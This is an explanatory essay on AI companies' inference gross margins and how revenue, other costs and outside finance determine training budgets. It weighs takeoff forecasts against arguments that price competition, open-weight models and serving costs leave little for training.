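# Inference Gross Margins and How Much AI Revenue Can Pay for Training

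## How revenue becomes a training budget

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chat answer or computer code. Companies like OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn most of their revenue by selling inference, through monthly subscriptions or at a price per token (a small piece of text). Inference requires chips, and the companies must pay for those chips before they can spend any revenue on the next model. An AI company's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after the cost of delivering inference. The higher the margin, the more AI development the company can fund from its own sales. People who forecast the pace of AI progress disagree about how much this matters.

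### Training, serving and internal inference

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that produce nothing useful. In training, a program repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Serving is inference for customers, including the many who use a free version. Companies also use inference internally, for instance to write their own software or to produce practice material for later models. Internal inference overlaps with training. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model attempts the same problem many times, and the program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing in that stage.

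Research compute is all computing that does not go to customers: experiments, training runs and internal inference. A company's training budget, T, is what it spends on research compute in a given period. The name is slightly misleading, because the final run that produces a released model is only part of T.

The same chips can do all of this work because it mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Serving passes data forward through the weights. Training does that too, then works backward to find how much each weight contributed to the error. But a large training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks over a fast network, while serving consists of many small separate requests, and its speed often depends on how quickly a chip can fetch weights from memory. In *‘Those two jobs need different physics’*, Athow and Hale (2026) report that the chief executive of Rebellions,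 which makes inference chips, thinks training and inference need different hardware. Rebellions has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it may turn out to be right. If so, a company could no longer move every chip freely between customers and researchers, but it could still move money between them, so the dollar calculations below would still apply.

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It compares this to an airline leasing aircraft, which has to start paying when the planes arrive, whether they are full or empty. In the short run, a company in that position has a roughly fixed stock of chips, and a chip that is serving customers is not available for research.

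### From revenue to the operating result

An income statement starts with revenue (R), the company's sales for the period. The next line is cost of revenue, the cost of delivering the product. At an AI company this is mostly the compute used to serve its models, plus smaller items such as customer support. Gross profit is revenue minus cost of revenue, and gross margin (m) is gross profit divided by revenue.

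The operating result, a profit or a loss, is gross profit minus the costs of running and building the company. These costs are split into research and development, which includes research compute and researchers' pay; sales and marketing; and general and administrative costs, such as lawyers and offices. OpenAI's audited statements, as reported by Zitron in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, use these same lines. Outsiders still have to guess what some of the lines contain. TechSpot says only that the research line "likely" reflects training and cost of revenue "likely" reflects inference.

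A company's net result is its operating result after interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial contracts. These items can be huge and have little to do with running models. Of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94.3 billion came from convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar contracts, which grew more valuable as the company did. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic paid out no cash for this part of the loss. The operating result is therefore a better guide to what a company can spend on training.

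The standard layout has one drawback here, which is that it puts research compute and researchers' salaries on the same line. Separating them gives a simple identity. Gross profit is mR. Let o be the share of revenue that goes to all costs other than serving and research compute: salaries, marketing, offices and so on. (Customer support and other small delivery costs already sit in cost of revenue, so o should not count them again.) What remains for research compute is (m − o)R. Add outside finance, F, the money from investors, lenders or a parent company that goes into research compute in the same period, and the result is the training budget:

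**T = σR + F, where σ = m − o**

The training share of revenue, σ, is the fraction of sales a company can spend on research compute without outside money. If a company spends less than σR on research compute, F is negative and the company is saving.

F counts what a company uses in the period, which can be far less than what it raises. Mowshowitz (2026) reckons in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand. F can also be far larger than a company's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors note in *OpenAI, adding it up* that OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, after a year in which its revenue was about $13 billion.

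The identity is true by definition, so it cannot settle any argument by itself, but anyone who uses it to make a claim about training budgets has to say which of the four quantities they expect to change. The quantities must also be measured on a consistent accounting basis. Stock-based pay is an expense in the accounts but uses no cash, so a σ calculated from an income statement will understate the cash available to a company that pays its staff heavily in stock. Leased equipment causes a similar mismatch, because the accounts spread its cost over several years.

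### An invented company at three margins

A company with revenue of $10 billion and other costs of $2 billion has an o of 20%. The table shows its financial position, in billions of dollars, at gross margins of 30%, 50% and 80%.

| Gross margin (m) | Cost of revenue | Gross profit | Other costs | Left for research compute | Training share (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
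| 50% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 60% |

From the top row to the bottom, the margin rises by a factor of about 2.7, but the money for research compute rises sixfold because the $2 billion of other costs is subtracted first, whatever the margin. A one percent rise in m raises σ by m/(m − o) percent, which is 3 percent at a 30% margin and about 1.3 percent at 80%, so the effect is strongest for companies with thin margins. If other costs exceed the gross margin, σ is negative. For example, if other costs were 35% of revenue, the company with the 30% margin would need half a billion dollars of outside money before it trained anything.

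Outside finance, by contrast, narrows the gap between training budgets. If investors put $5 billion into research compute in every case, the budgets are $6 billion, $8 billion and $11 billion, and the sixfold gap shrinks to less than twofold. With $50 billion from investors, the budgets would be $51 billion, $53 billion and $56 billion, and an outsider could hardly tell from them which company had the best margin.

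Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who describes a company that spends $10 on inference capacity and takes in $50 of revenue. Patel says it can then "incrementally spend all of that profit on training." The company's gross margin is 80%, and spending all of the profit on training requires o to be zero. With o at 20%, as in the table, a quarter of the gross profit goes elsewhere. But Patel says "incrementally," and o is probably lower than average on new revenue, because costs such as lawyers and offices don't grow in proportion to sales. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) similarly say in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that marketing spending typically grows more slowly than revenue. If other costs do too, σ will rise towards m as a company grows.

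The example holds revenue fixed while the margin changes, which rarely happens at real companies. A price cut lowers the margin but usually brings in more business, so gross profit can rise or fall.

### Gross, compute and operating margins

Reports about AI companies use several margins, and confusing them leads to errors far larger than most disagreements over forecasts. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting all cost of revenue, while compute margin subtracts only the cost of serving compute. Operating margin subtracts the cost of revenue plus research, marketing and all other operating expenses.

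Compute margin has no official definition, so companies can calculate it as they like. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* gives the best-known figure, 70% for OpenAI in October 2025, which counts only the cost of running models for paying users. Sevilla and colleagues also count the cost of free users, and estimate a gross margin of about 30% for roughly the same period. Both figures could be correct, but only a margin that includes free users is useful for calculating a training budget, since the company also has to pay for the chips that serve them.

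Free users also make gross margins harder to compare, because a company might count the cost of serving them as either a cost of revenue or a marketing expense. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that the sales and marketing figure reported for OpenAI in the first half of 2025 includes this cost. Suppose the invented company with the 50% margin moves $1 billion of free-user serving from cost of revenue to marketing. Its gross margin rises to 60% and o rises from 20% to 30%, but σ stays at 30% because total spending hasn't changed. This is a good reason to compare companies on σ where the data allow it, and to be cautious about a gross margin reported alone.

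OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out of their margins because they see it as a division of profits, not a true cost of running models. That seems fair for judging whether AI models make money in general, but an estimate of OpenAI's training budget has to account for the payment because OpenAI cannot spend that money on chips.

A company can earn money on every query and still lose billions. The invented company with the 50% margin takes in $2 for every $1 it spends on delivery. If it spends $5 billion on delivery, $2 billion on other things and $9 billion on research compute, its revenue is $10 billion and its operating loss for the year is $6 billion, which investors have to cover. Serving more customers at the same margin would shrink this loss, whereas it would increase the losses of a company that sells each query below cost.

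Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have made a stronger claim, that each model earns back its own development cost and the company loses money only because the next model costs so much more. For example, a model might cost $2 billion to develop and bring in $3 billion of gross profit the following year, while the company spends $6 billion on its successor. The company would then lose $3 billion that year even though the model earned $1 billion more than it cost to develop. Sevilla and colleagues test this claim, which depends on how long a model keeps its customers, and conclude that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did not last long enough. To pay for itself, a model needs both a healthy margin on each query and enough time in use to recover its development cost.

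### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

AI companies often announce run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds monthly subscription revenue multiplied by 12, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). Recognised revenue is the amount that accounting rules allow a company to count as earned in a period, for service it has delivered.

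Only recognised revenue, not run-rate, belongs in the identity, because T is spending over a period and has to match sales over the same period. If a company's sales grow at a steady rate and triple over a year, its run-rate at the end of December is about 65% higher than the revenue it earned during the year. The invented company would then report $10 billion of revenue and could announce a run-rate of $16.5 billion. Applying a σ of 30% to the run-rate gives $4.9 billion for research compute, when only $3 billion was available. OpenAI had a similar gap in 2025, with an annualised figure above $20 billion at the end of the year and about $13.1 billion in actual revenue. As a forecast of the next year's revenue, a run-rate is too low if growth continues and too high if sales fall.

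An AI company's reported revenue and gross margin depend partly on how it records sales made through cloud marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly put the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at more than 40%. If the seller in such a deal is the principal, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue, and if it is an agent, it counts only its own cut. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to examine this closely. Suppose a customer pays $100, the marketplace keeps $20 and serving costs $40. The AI company has $40 of gross profit to spend in either case, but its gross margin is 40% if it records the full $100 and treats the marketplace's fee as a cost of revenue, and 50% if it records $80.

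### Why forecasters need a training budget

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI goes from today's abilities to far beyond human ones. Research compute is usually one of its main inputs, since larger training runs and more experiments tend to produce better AI. Anyone who builds such a model therefore has to assume how T will change over the coming years, even if they don't state where the money comes from.

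Some forecasters leave margins out and project compute or investment directly. Critics of the industry's finances argue that serving costs and price competition will leave little for training once investors lose patience. A more optimistic group expects serving profits to cover the cost of training, as in the LessWrong essay *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*. These groups disagree about how long F can stay large relative to σR, whether m will hold up as rivals cut prices, and how much the changes in T that margins could plausibly cause would shift the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability.

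## The case for leaving margins out of takeoff forecasts

The best-known takeoff models leave out gross margins. In most of them, the money for training does not come from AI sales, so it would not be quite right to criticise them for counting on money that companies will in fact spend on serving. Some modellers set training spending as a share of economic output, one model has an imaginary planner choose it, and another forecast derives the compute from the number of chips that factories can make.

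### How the models set spending on training

In the Biological Anchors report (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and then projected when someone could afford it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists three trends behind the second step: better algorithms, cheaper computing and a growing willingness to spend. Cotra directly chose a path for willingness to spend. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates this path as spending on the largest training run doubling every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then growing at 3% a year. Cotra based the 1% threshold on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The buyer could as easily be a government as a company, so the projection doesn't depend on having customers.

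Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's work to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The median estimate was about three years. Spending on the largest training run is now modeled as the world's spending on AI computing multiplied by the fraction that goes into one run. Both rise quickly once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic value, which happens in the model when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. World spending then doubles about every three years. Davidson based that pace on the growth of the chip industry and the chipmaker TSMC, on wartime munitions production, and on the time it takes to build a chip factory. Davidson adds in a note that the money could come from companies reinvesting AI revenue or from investors impressed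 by demonstrations, but does not model either in detail.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson leaves margins out partly because he expects the world's supply of compute after the wake-up to depend on how fast factories can produce chips, not on how much buyers will pay. If he is right, higher margins at every AI company would mostly raise the price of chips. Margins would still matter to a single company trying to outbid the others, but Davidson lets one buyer use up to about 10% of the world's compute for a training run without working out how it pays.

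The *Takeoff speeds report* comes closest to revenue where it caps world spending on AI compute at 10% of world output. About 60% of output now goes to wages, and users might pay a comparable amount to rent chips that do the same work. Davidson cuts this to 10% to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the chance that AI work will be cheaper. At the cap, the largest training run would take a tenth of the spending on compute. Even with other runs and experiments added, the report is far from treating all AI revenue as available for training.

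*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, has no companies in it. A planner tries to maximise people's consumption over time, subject to two limits:

**consumption + investment ≤ world output**

**training compute + running compute ≤ total compute**

Because of the second limit, *GATE* accounts for the compute used for serving, but it has no prices and therefore no revenue or margin. Epoch AI lists the missing market structure among the model's limitations.

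Epoch AI suggests that the planner may still be a reasonable guide if the important markets are competitive, but training costs make this doubtful. Training is a fixed cost, because the trained weights can run on any number of chips, whereas running a model costs something every time. If several companies had equally good models, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, leaving little to pay for training. The planner avoids this problem by paying for training out of the whole world's income. An optional setting in *GATE* makes the planner undervalue research into better chips and algorithms, because private investors would capture only part of the benefit, but this setting does not apply to training compute.

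The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, looks more like a company's accounts because it projects revenue beside the cost of compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) starts from chip production, which increases the world's stock of AI compute 2.25-fold a year, and assumes that the leading company's share of that stock will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027. Dean uses revenue to judge whether a purchase is plausible, but not to set the budget. In the forecast, Meta's share of the world's chips shrinks because its AI revenue does not justify faster expansion.

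| Model | What sets the compute | AI revenue | Serving | Split of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Willingness to spend, up to 1% of US GDP | Absent | Absent | Covers only the largest training run |
| Davidson | World spending and chip production | Absent | Uses compute, has no dollar cost | Largest run gets up to about 10% of world compute |
| *GATE* | A planner dividing world output | Absent | Competes with training for compute | The planner chooses |
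| Dean | Chip production and the leader's share | Projected beside cost | Takes a share of the company's compute | Serving falls from 33% to 13% |

### The margin implied by *AI 2027*

Dean also projects how the leading company divides its compute. Serving takes 33% in 2024, 28% in 2026 and 13% by the end of 2027. Training runs fall from 40% to 20%, while research experiments grow from 4% to 35%. Combining these shares with Dean's projections of revenue and compute cost gives an implied compute margin, if a chip costs the same for every use. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

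| Year | Revenue | Compute cost | Serving | Implied compute margin | Left after serving | Other compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 16 | 5 | 66% | 9 | 11 |
| 2026 | 45 | 40 | 11 | 75% | 34 | 29 |
| 2027 | 140 | 100 | 17 | 88% | 123 | 83 |

Dean gives somewhat different compute costs in a more detailed breakdown, which would move these margins by up to seven points, but the margin rises steeply either way. The company cannot pay for its other compute out of sales in 2024 or 2025, but in 2026 it can, with about $5 billion left for salaries and everything else. If the compute margin had stayed at 50%, revenue of $140 billion in 2027 would leave only $70 billion after serving, less than the $83 billion of other compute. Dean accounts for serving costs, but the scenario's finances depend on those costs growing much more slowly than revenue.

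None of these four models assumes that all revenue is available for training. Dylan Patel's remark about spending all of the profit on training comes closest, but even Patel subtracts the cost of inference first. The charge of overstatement applies directly to any simple forecast that raises training budgets in line with revenue without accounting for serving and other costs. It applies only indirectly to Cotra, Davidson and *GATE*, in that real companies may be unable to afford the training these models project.

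### Constant margins and growth rates

Forecasters have a simple mathematical reason to ignore margins. Without outside finance, the training budget is σR, where R is revenue and σ is the share of it spent on training. If revenue triples and σ stays the same, the training budget triples too, whether σ is 10% or 60%. Forecasters usually start from training runs that companies have paid for, and the size of those runs already reflects today's margins. If margins had been lower, companies that fund training from revenue would have trained smaller models, and the forecasts would have started from those.

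*GATE* has a similar starting point. Epoch AI set the share of tasks that AI has already automated so that the model's compute spending, as a share of world output, matches the actual figure.

This argument holds only if gross margin and other costs stay at the same share of revenue and outside finance grows as fast as revenue. If σ doubles from 30% to 60% over three years, a training budget funded from sales grows about 26% a year faster than revenue during those years, and then the extra growth stops. If σ halves over three years, the budget grows about 21% a year more slowly than revenue. Dean's implied margin rises from 50% to 88% in three years, so the argument does not apply to *AI 2027*.

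In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that although neither Cotra nor Davidson had modelled profits, both had come close on willingness to spend. They badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting training to become about 30% more efficient each year when it became about three times more efficient. When John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer figures from Epoch AI, the projected arrival of AGI (AI that can do practically all cognitive work) moved from 2043 to 2030. The error in algorithmic progress compounded every year, whereas a margin that is wrong but constant shifts the budget only once.

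However, investors covered large losses at AI companies during this period, so accurate forecasts of spending in those years are weak evidence about a time when companies have to fund their spending from revenue.

### Compute used for customers

Money spent on serving may still contribute to takeoff. In Davidson's model, AI can replace workers only if there are enough chips to run it on, and the economic growth that follows increases spending on training. Running a model for longer can also make up for less training, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. *GATE* includes this trade-off. In one worked example, a model trained with 10<sup>30</sup> operations can match one trained with 10<sup>31</sup> if it gets 100 times as much compute to run on. A company's total compute might then be a better guide to what its AI can do than its training budget, and a low margin would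 do less harm, because the money spent on serving still pays for chips.

According to *GATE*, most individual techniques for this substitution can shift compute between training and running by a factor of only 10 to 100. Combining techniques extends the range somewhat, but beyond that range a harder task requires a larger training run.

How customers use the compute also matters. An AI that drafts advertisements adds to the economy without helping to build the next model. Total compute can stand in for research compute only if customers use much of it to advance AI, or if the growth they create leads to more investment in AI. A company that funds its investment from revenue gets that money through its prices and margins.

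A company could also move chips from serving customers to research. In Dean's scenario, the leading company does this in 2027, delaying the release of its best models and giving more of its compute to internal work. The compute used for serving still grows, from the equivalent of about 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 2 million in 2027, but research compute grows much faster. Even chips poorly suited to training could be useful, since AI systems that do research also need inference. Dean expects these systems to run mostly on specialised inference chips.

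Such a switch would bring a limited, one-time gain. At Dean's 2026 share of 28%, moving every serving chip to other work would raise the compute available for that work by about 39%. A company that used half of its chips to serve customers could double its research compute. Thin margins are therefore less of an obstacle in an emergency than they look, because the company could use its serving chips as a reserve.

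Using that reserve would be expensive. The company would lose revenue from the affected customers while still paying for the chips, so it would need plenty of cash or very patient investors. It would also need control of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that the developers may be unable to move this capacity to research. Anthropic makes a large share of its sales through those three companies, so it may not control a good part of the compute serving its customers.

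### Investors who pay ahead of revenue

Investors can pay for training years before the revenue arrives. In 2023 Davidson estimated AI investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, and thought that systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions a year to world output. Anyone who believed that would have good reason to spend far more than AI companies were earning. Dean's leading company spends more on compute than it receives in revenue until 2026. While outside funding is this large, the current margin has little effect on the training budget.

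But investors expect a return, which ultimately has to come from future profits. Suppose they want $10 billion a year from a company whose other costs take 20% of revenue. If the company spent nothing more on research compute, it could pay them from revenue of about $17 billion with a gross margin of 80%, but would need $100 billion with a margin of 30%. For this defence to work, investors have to believe in healthy margins later on, or at least that they can sell their shares to someone who does. A government that wanted advanced AI for military reasons might not care about margins at all, and in that case Cotra's comparison with the Manhattan Project would be apt.

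Outside finance also has to keep up with the budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, or somewhat more, at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, in Epoch AI's view, continued scaling "would require an economic transformation."

Davidson allows spending on the largest training run to reach about 1% of world GDP, or roughly $1 trillion at the current size of the economy, although most simulations reach AGI before spending gets that high. If AI had already transformed the economy by then, sales might cover such a run. Otherwise, investors or governments would have to provide the money, even though their earlier spending had produced much less revenue.

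## The case that serving costs and competition leave little for training

Investors will keep paying for training ahead of revenue only if they expect AI companies to earn good margins later, and many critics think this expectation is wrong. The journalist Ed Zitron argues in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* that AI companies sell inference for less than it costs to deliver. Other critics accept that inference is profitable today, but expect the profit to disappear as models become interchangeable. Analysts at RBC Wealth Management say in *The commoditization of AI models and compute* that model providers may increasingly have to compete on price.

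Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapur, give the best academic statement of the competition argument in *Up the Stack* (2026). They expect AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution but doubt that anyone can make lasting profits by selling access to models. They think AI companies will have to profit from products built on the models instead.

### Why equal models sell at cost

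The argument rests on Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products compete on price. Suppose companies A and B have equally good models, and each pays $2 to serve a million tokens. If A charges $6, B can take all of A's customers by charging $5.90, and A then has to charge even less. The undercutting stops at $2, where both companies have a gross margin of zero.

Suppose also that each company spent $1.5 billion on training. It cannot get that money back by refusing to sell, so selling at any price above $2 is better than not selling. Both companies would like to charge a price that covers training, but neither can keep charging it while the other undercuts it.

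Now suppose A improves its model, and buyers value the improvement at $3 per million tokens. B loses money if it charges less than $2, so A can charge just under $5 and keep every customer. Its gross margin is about 60%. If A sells 100 trillion tokens a month, it makes $300 million of gross profit and recovers its training cost in five months, or in seven and a half if other costs take 20% of revenue. When B catches up, the price returns to $2. A's monthly revenue falls from $500 million to $200 million, its gross profit falls to zero, and its next model depends entirely on outside finance.

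A company can also earn a margin by being more efficient than its competitors. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform on which providers bid for users' queries, and proves that the winner's average profit per query approaches the difference between its cost and the next-cheapest qualified provider's. If A could serve a million tokens for $1.50 while B still paid $2, A would make a profit of up to 50 cents.

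Narayanan and Kapur argue that inference is unusually close to the textbook case of price competition. At least three companies have similar models and similar costs, and public benchmarks make the similarity of the models obvious. The companies can all sell everywhere and change their prices freely. Railways, telecoms and airlines offer some historical support, since all three created far more value than their owners kept. Airlines typically earn net margins of 2–4%. But Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, thinks regulation was the main reason that railways, electricity and telecoms companies kept so little, and AI companies don't face that kind of price regulation.

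Narayanan and Kapur also argue that higher sales cannot make up for thin margins. At a net margin of 5%, recovering $4–8 trillion of infrastructure investment over five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. This probably counts the infrastructure twice, because net margin already subtracts the cost of chips and buildings. The calculation is more useful for showing that a 5% margin leaves very little to train the next model at any plausible level of sales.

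One reply is that models differ, and small differences can be worth a lot. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) compares models by the cost of a finished task instead of the price of a token. In its example, each failed attempt wastes $17 of a worker's time, and an attempt costs about 60 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and about 13 cents with Meta's Muse Spark. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, a finished task costs an average of $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark, including failed attempts.

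Rolfes assumed these success rates rather than measured them. The advantage would vanish if Muse Spark reached 87.6%, less than three points below Opus. So buyers may have good reason to pay a large premium for a slightly better model, but a company that loses its lead can quickly lose the whole premium.

Another reply is that if nobody can recover training costs, some companies will stop training new models, and the survivors can then raise prices. In 2024 the economist Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described fierce competition among AI companies, but also large economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. The prospect of fewer sellers is a good reason to doubt that a price war would last forever, as long as no one gives comparable models away.

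### Open weights as a ceiling on price

Several companies give models away by publishing their weights, and anyone with suitable chips can then run these open-weight models and sell the output. Companies that host the same model sell the same product and have no training cost to recover, so competition pushes their price towards the cost of serving. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital makes a similar point about companies that rent out chips, and compares them to airlines.

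The hosts' price limits what a closed company can charge, even if it has no closed rival:

**highest price = price of the open model + value of the closed model's lead**

If hosts charge $2 for an open model and a lab's lead over it is worth $3 to customers, the lab can charge at most $5. For tasks the open model does equally well, the lead is worth nothing and the limit is $2. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the limit applies even if few customers switch, because they can threaten to switch when negotiating. One of its examples is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was broadly comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price.

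*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that companies with closed models cut prices after each major open-model release. Serving costs were also falling over the same period, so the timing alone does not show how much of each cut was due to open models.

Spending more on training may not raise the limit by much. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), each extra dollar spent on training has produced a smaller advantage over open models. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the outputs of a better one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also finds that the gap between open and closed models remains narrow and shows no sign of widening.

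However, a narrow gap on benchmarks can still be worth a great deal to customers. The same study cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. If the models were interchangeable, a twentyfold price difference should not last long. Some customers may just not have switched yet, but many must think the better model is worth the extra money.

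The ceiling also depends on someone continuing to pay to train open models. A developer that publishes its weights is even less likely to recover its training cost than one that keeps them secret, so it needs another source of income or another motive. Some closed companies also have other income. Rolfes estimates that Meta sells Muse Spark below the cost of serving it and covers the loss from advertising, and that Google could do much the same with a better model. Such competition would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most, but it would reduce the industry's total training much less if Google and Meta kept using their advertising profits to train new models.

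### How long a lead lasts

A company with a better model can charge more only until its rivals catch up. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. They estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue and $2 billion in gross profit in those four months, after spending around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch.

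At the same monthly revenue, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of about 83% to recover the $5 billion in four months. It would have needed 42% with eight months and 28% with a year, so a longer lead lowers the required margin.

Some critics conclude that research belongs in the cost of delivering the product. A reader commenting on the newsletter Obsolete compares research to ripening fruit that is worthless within months. According to Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, Zitron has also moved towards counting training costs in the gross margin. Counting them is fair when asking whether AI companies will ever make money. But it does not help estimate a training budget, because the budget is supposed to measure the money spent on the next model. If we subtract that money first, we will conclude that a company has nothing left for training when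 it has just spent billions on it.

A company can also keep renewing its lead, and much of what it learns from one model carries over to the next. The pseudonymous essayist thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, accepts that this works while progress is fast, but expects price competition to take over if progress slows. Anthropic seems to see a similar danger, since Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its research.

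Rapid progress lets AI companies keep selling models that are better than those of lower-priced rivals. The competition argument is therefore weakest against forecasts of fast takeoff, which assume rapid progress. Rivals catch up when progress slows, so a collapse in margins would be more likely to prolong a slowdown than to start one.

### Free users and flat-rate subscriptions

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that 40–50% of OpenAI's spending on inference in 2025 went to free users. In the two-company example, if A serves one free token for every token it sells, its cost per million paid tokens is $4 instead of $2. While it has its lead and charges $5, its margin is 20% instead of 60%. Once the lead is gone and the price is $2, it loses $2 on every million tokens it sells.

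Free users can bring in revenue. Some become subscribers, and Sevilla and colleagues think advertising could earn OpenAI $2–15 billion a year without any new users.

Zitron focuses on subscriptions. A gym can charge a flat fee because its members cost about the same to serve, but a person who has a chatbot write software all day costs far more than one who asks it an occasional question. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, cost individuals $10 a month in early 2023, when Microsoft reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average user and up to $80 on some. In 2026 Microsoft announced that Copilot would charge by usage.

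Zitron also reports that Anthropic let subscribers use at least $8 of computing for each dollar they paid. He seems to be valuing the tokens at Anthropic's list prices rather than at what they cost to serve. If the list price is four times the cost of serving, $8 of tokens costs Anthropic $2. It would then lose money on subscribers who used their whole allowance but make money on those who used less than half.

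Zitron expects many customers to leave once they have to pay for what they use. Anthropic's revenue so far suggests otherwise, since about 80% of the $16.28 billion it took in during the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But some customers are complaining about their bills. The chief executive of one technology company told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models is "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has kept its AI spending roughly flat while using more tokens, according to RBC Wealth Management.

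### Switching costs

If switching suppliers costs a buyer the equivalent of $1 per million tokens, supplier A can charge its customers up to $3 per million even when supplier B sells an equally good model for $2. A programmer may only have to change one setting to switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* points out that businesses may have more to do, since each provider has its own format for connecting a model to other software.

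Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to make switching harder on purpose. An AI agent that has worked with a team for a year may hold the team's documents, habits and much of its unwritten knowledge, and a rival's agent would have to start without them. Profits from such products would pay for training just as well as profits from selling tokens. But these products also need sales staff and engineers who work inside customers' businesses, so the share of revenue left for training would rise by less than the gross margin.

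Anthropic has not locked in many customers yet. Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that the company is offering discounts to those who commit to minimum spending over several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, which is roughly four months of revenue at the average rate of the previous six months.

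### Scarce and surplus chips

In the example, A can win all of B's customers because it has enough chips to serve them. If both companies are already using all their chips, neither gains by cutting its price, and the price rises until demand matches supply. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects this kind of scarcity to keep AI companies' margins high. Supply was tight in July 2026, when Rolfes estimated that buyers had already claimed about 98% of available high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

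Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary. Even while it lasts, chipmakers and cloud companies can raise their prices and take much of the gain. An AI company with a long contract at an old price keeps more of the gain, at least until the contract ends.

Those contracts become a burden if demand is lower than expected. Chips under a long contract are a fixed cost, like the land and machines of the widget factory in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. A company with idle chips gains from any sale that covers electricity and other running costs, so a glut could push the price in the example below $2 and make gross margins negative. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, according to Kahn, and owes much of it regardless of usage.

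### What would count as evidence

Zitron claims that companies lose money on inference, which would mean low or negative gross margins. In Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble Vol. 2*, he could not see how Anthropic would reach its projected 75% gross margin by 2028. Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was $2.4 billion, which gives a margin of about 85%. Palazzolo cites this margin against skeptics in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The Information has reported that Anthropic leaves free users out of this cost, so the margin on all serving is lower, but Zitron's claim now looks wrong for Anthropic. It also looks wrong for OpenAI, whose audited accounts show a gross margin of 43% in 2025.

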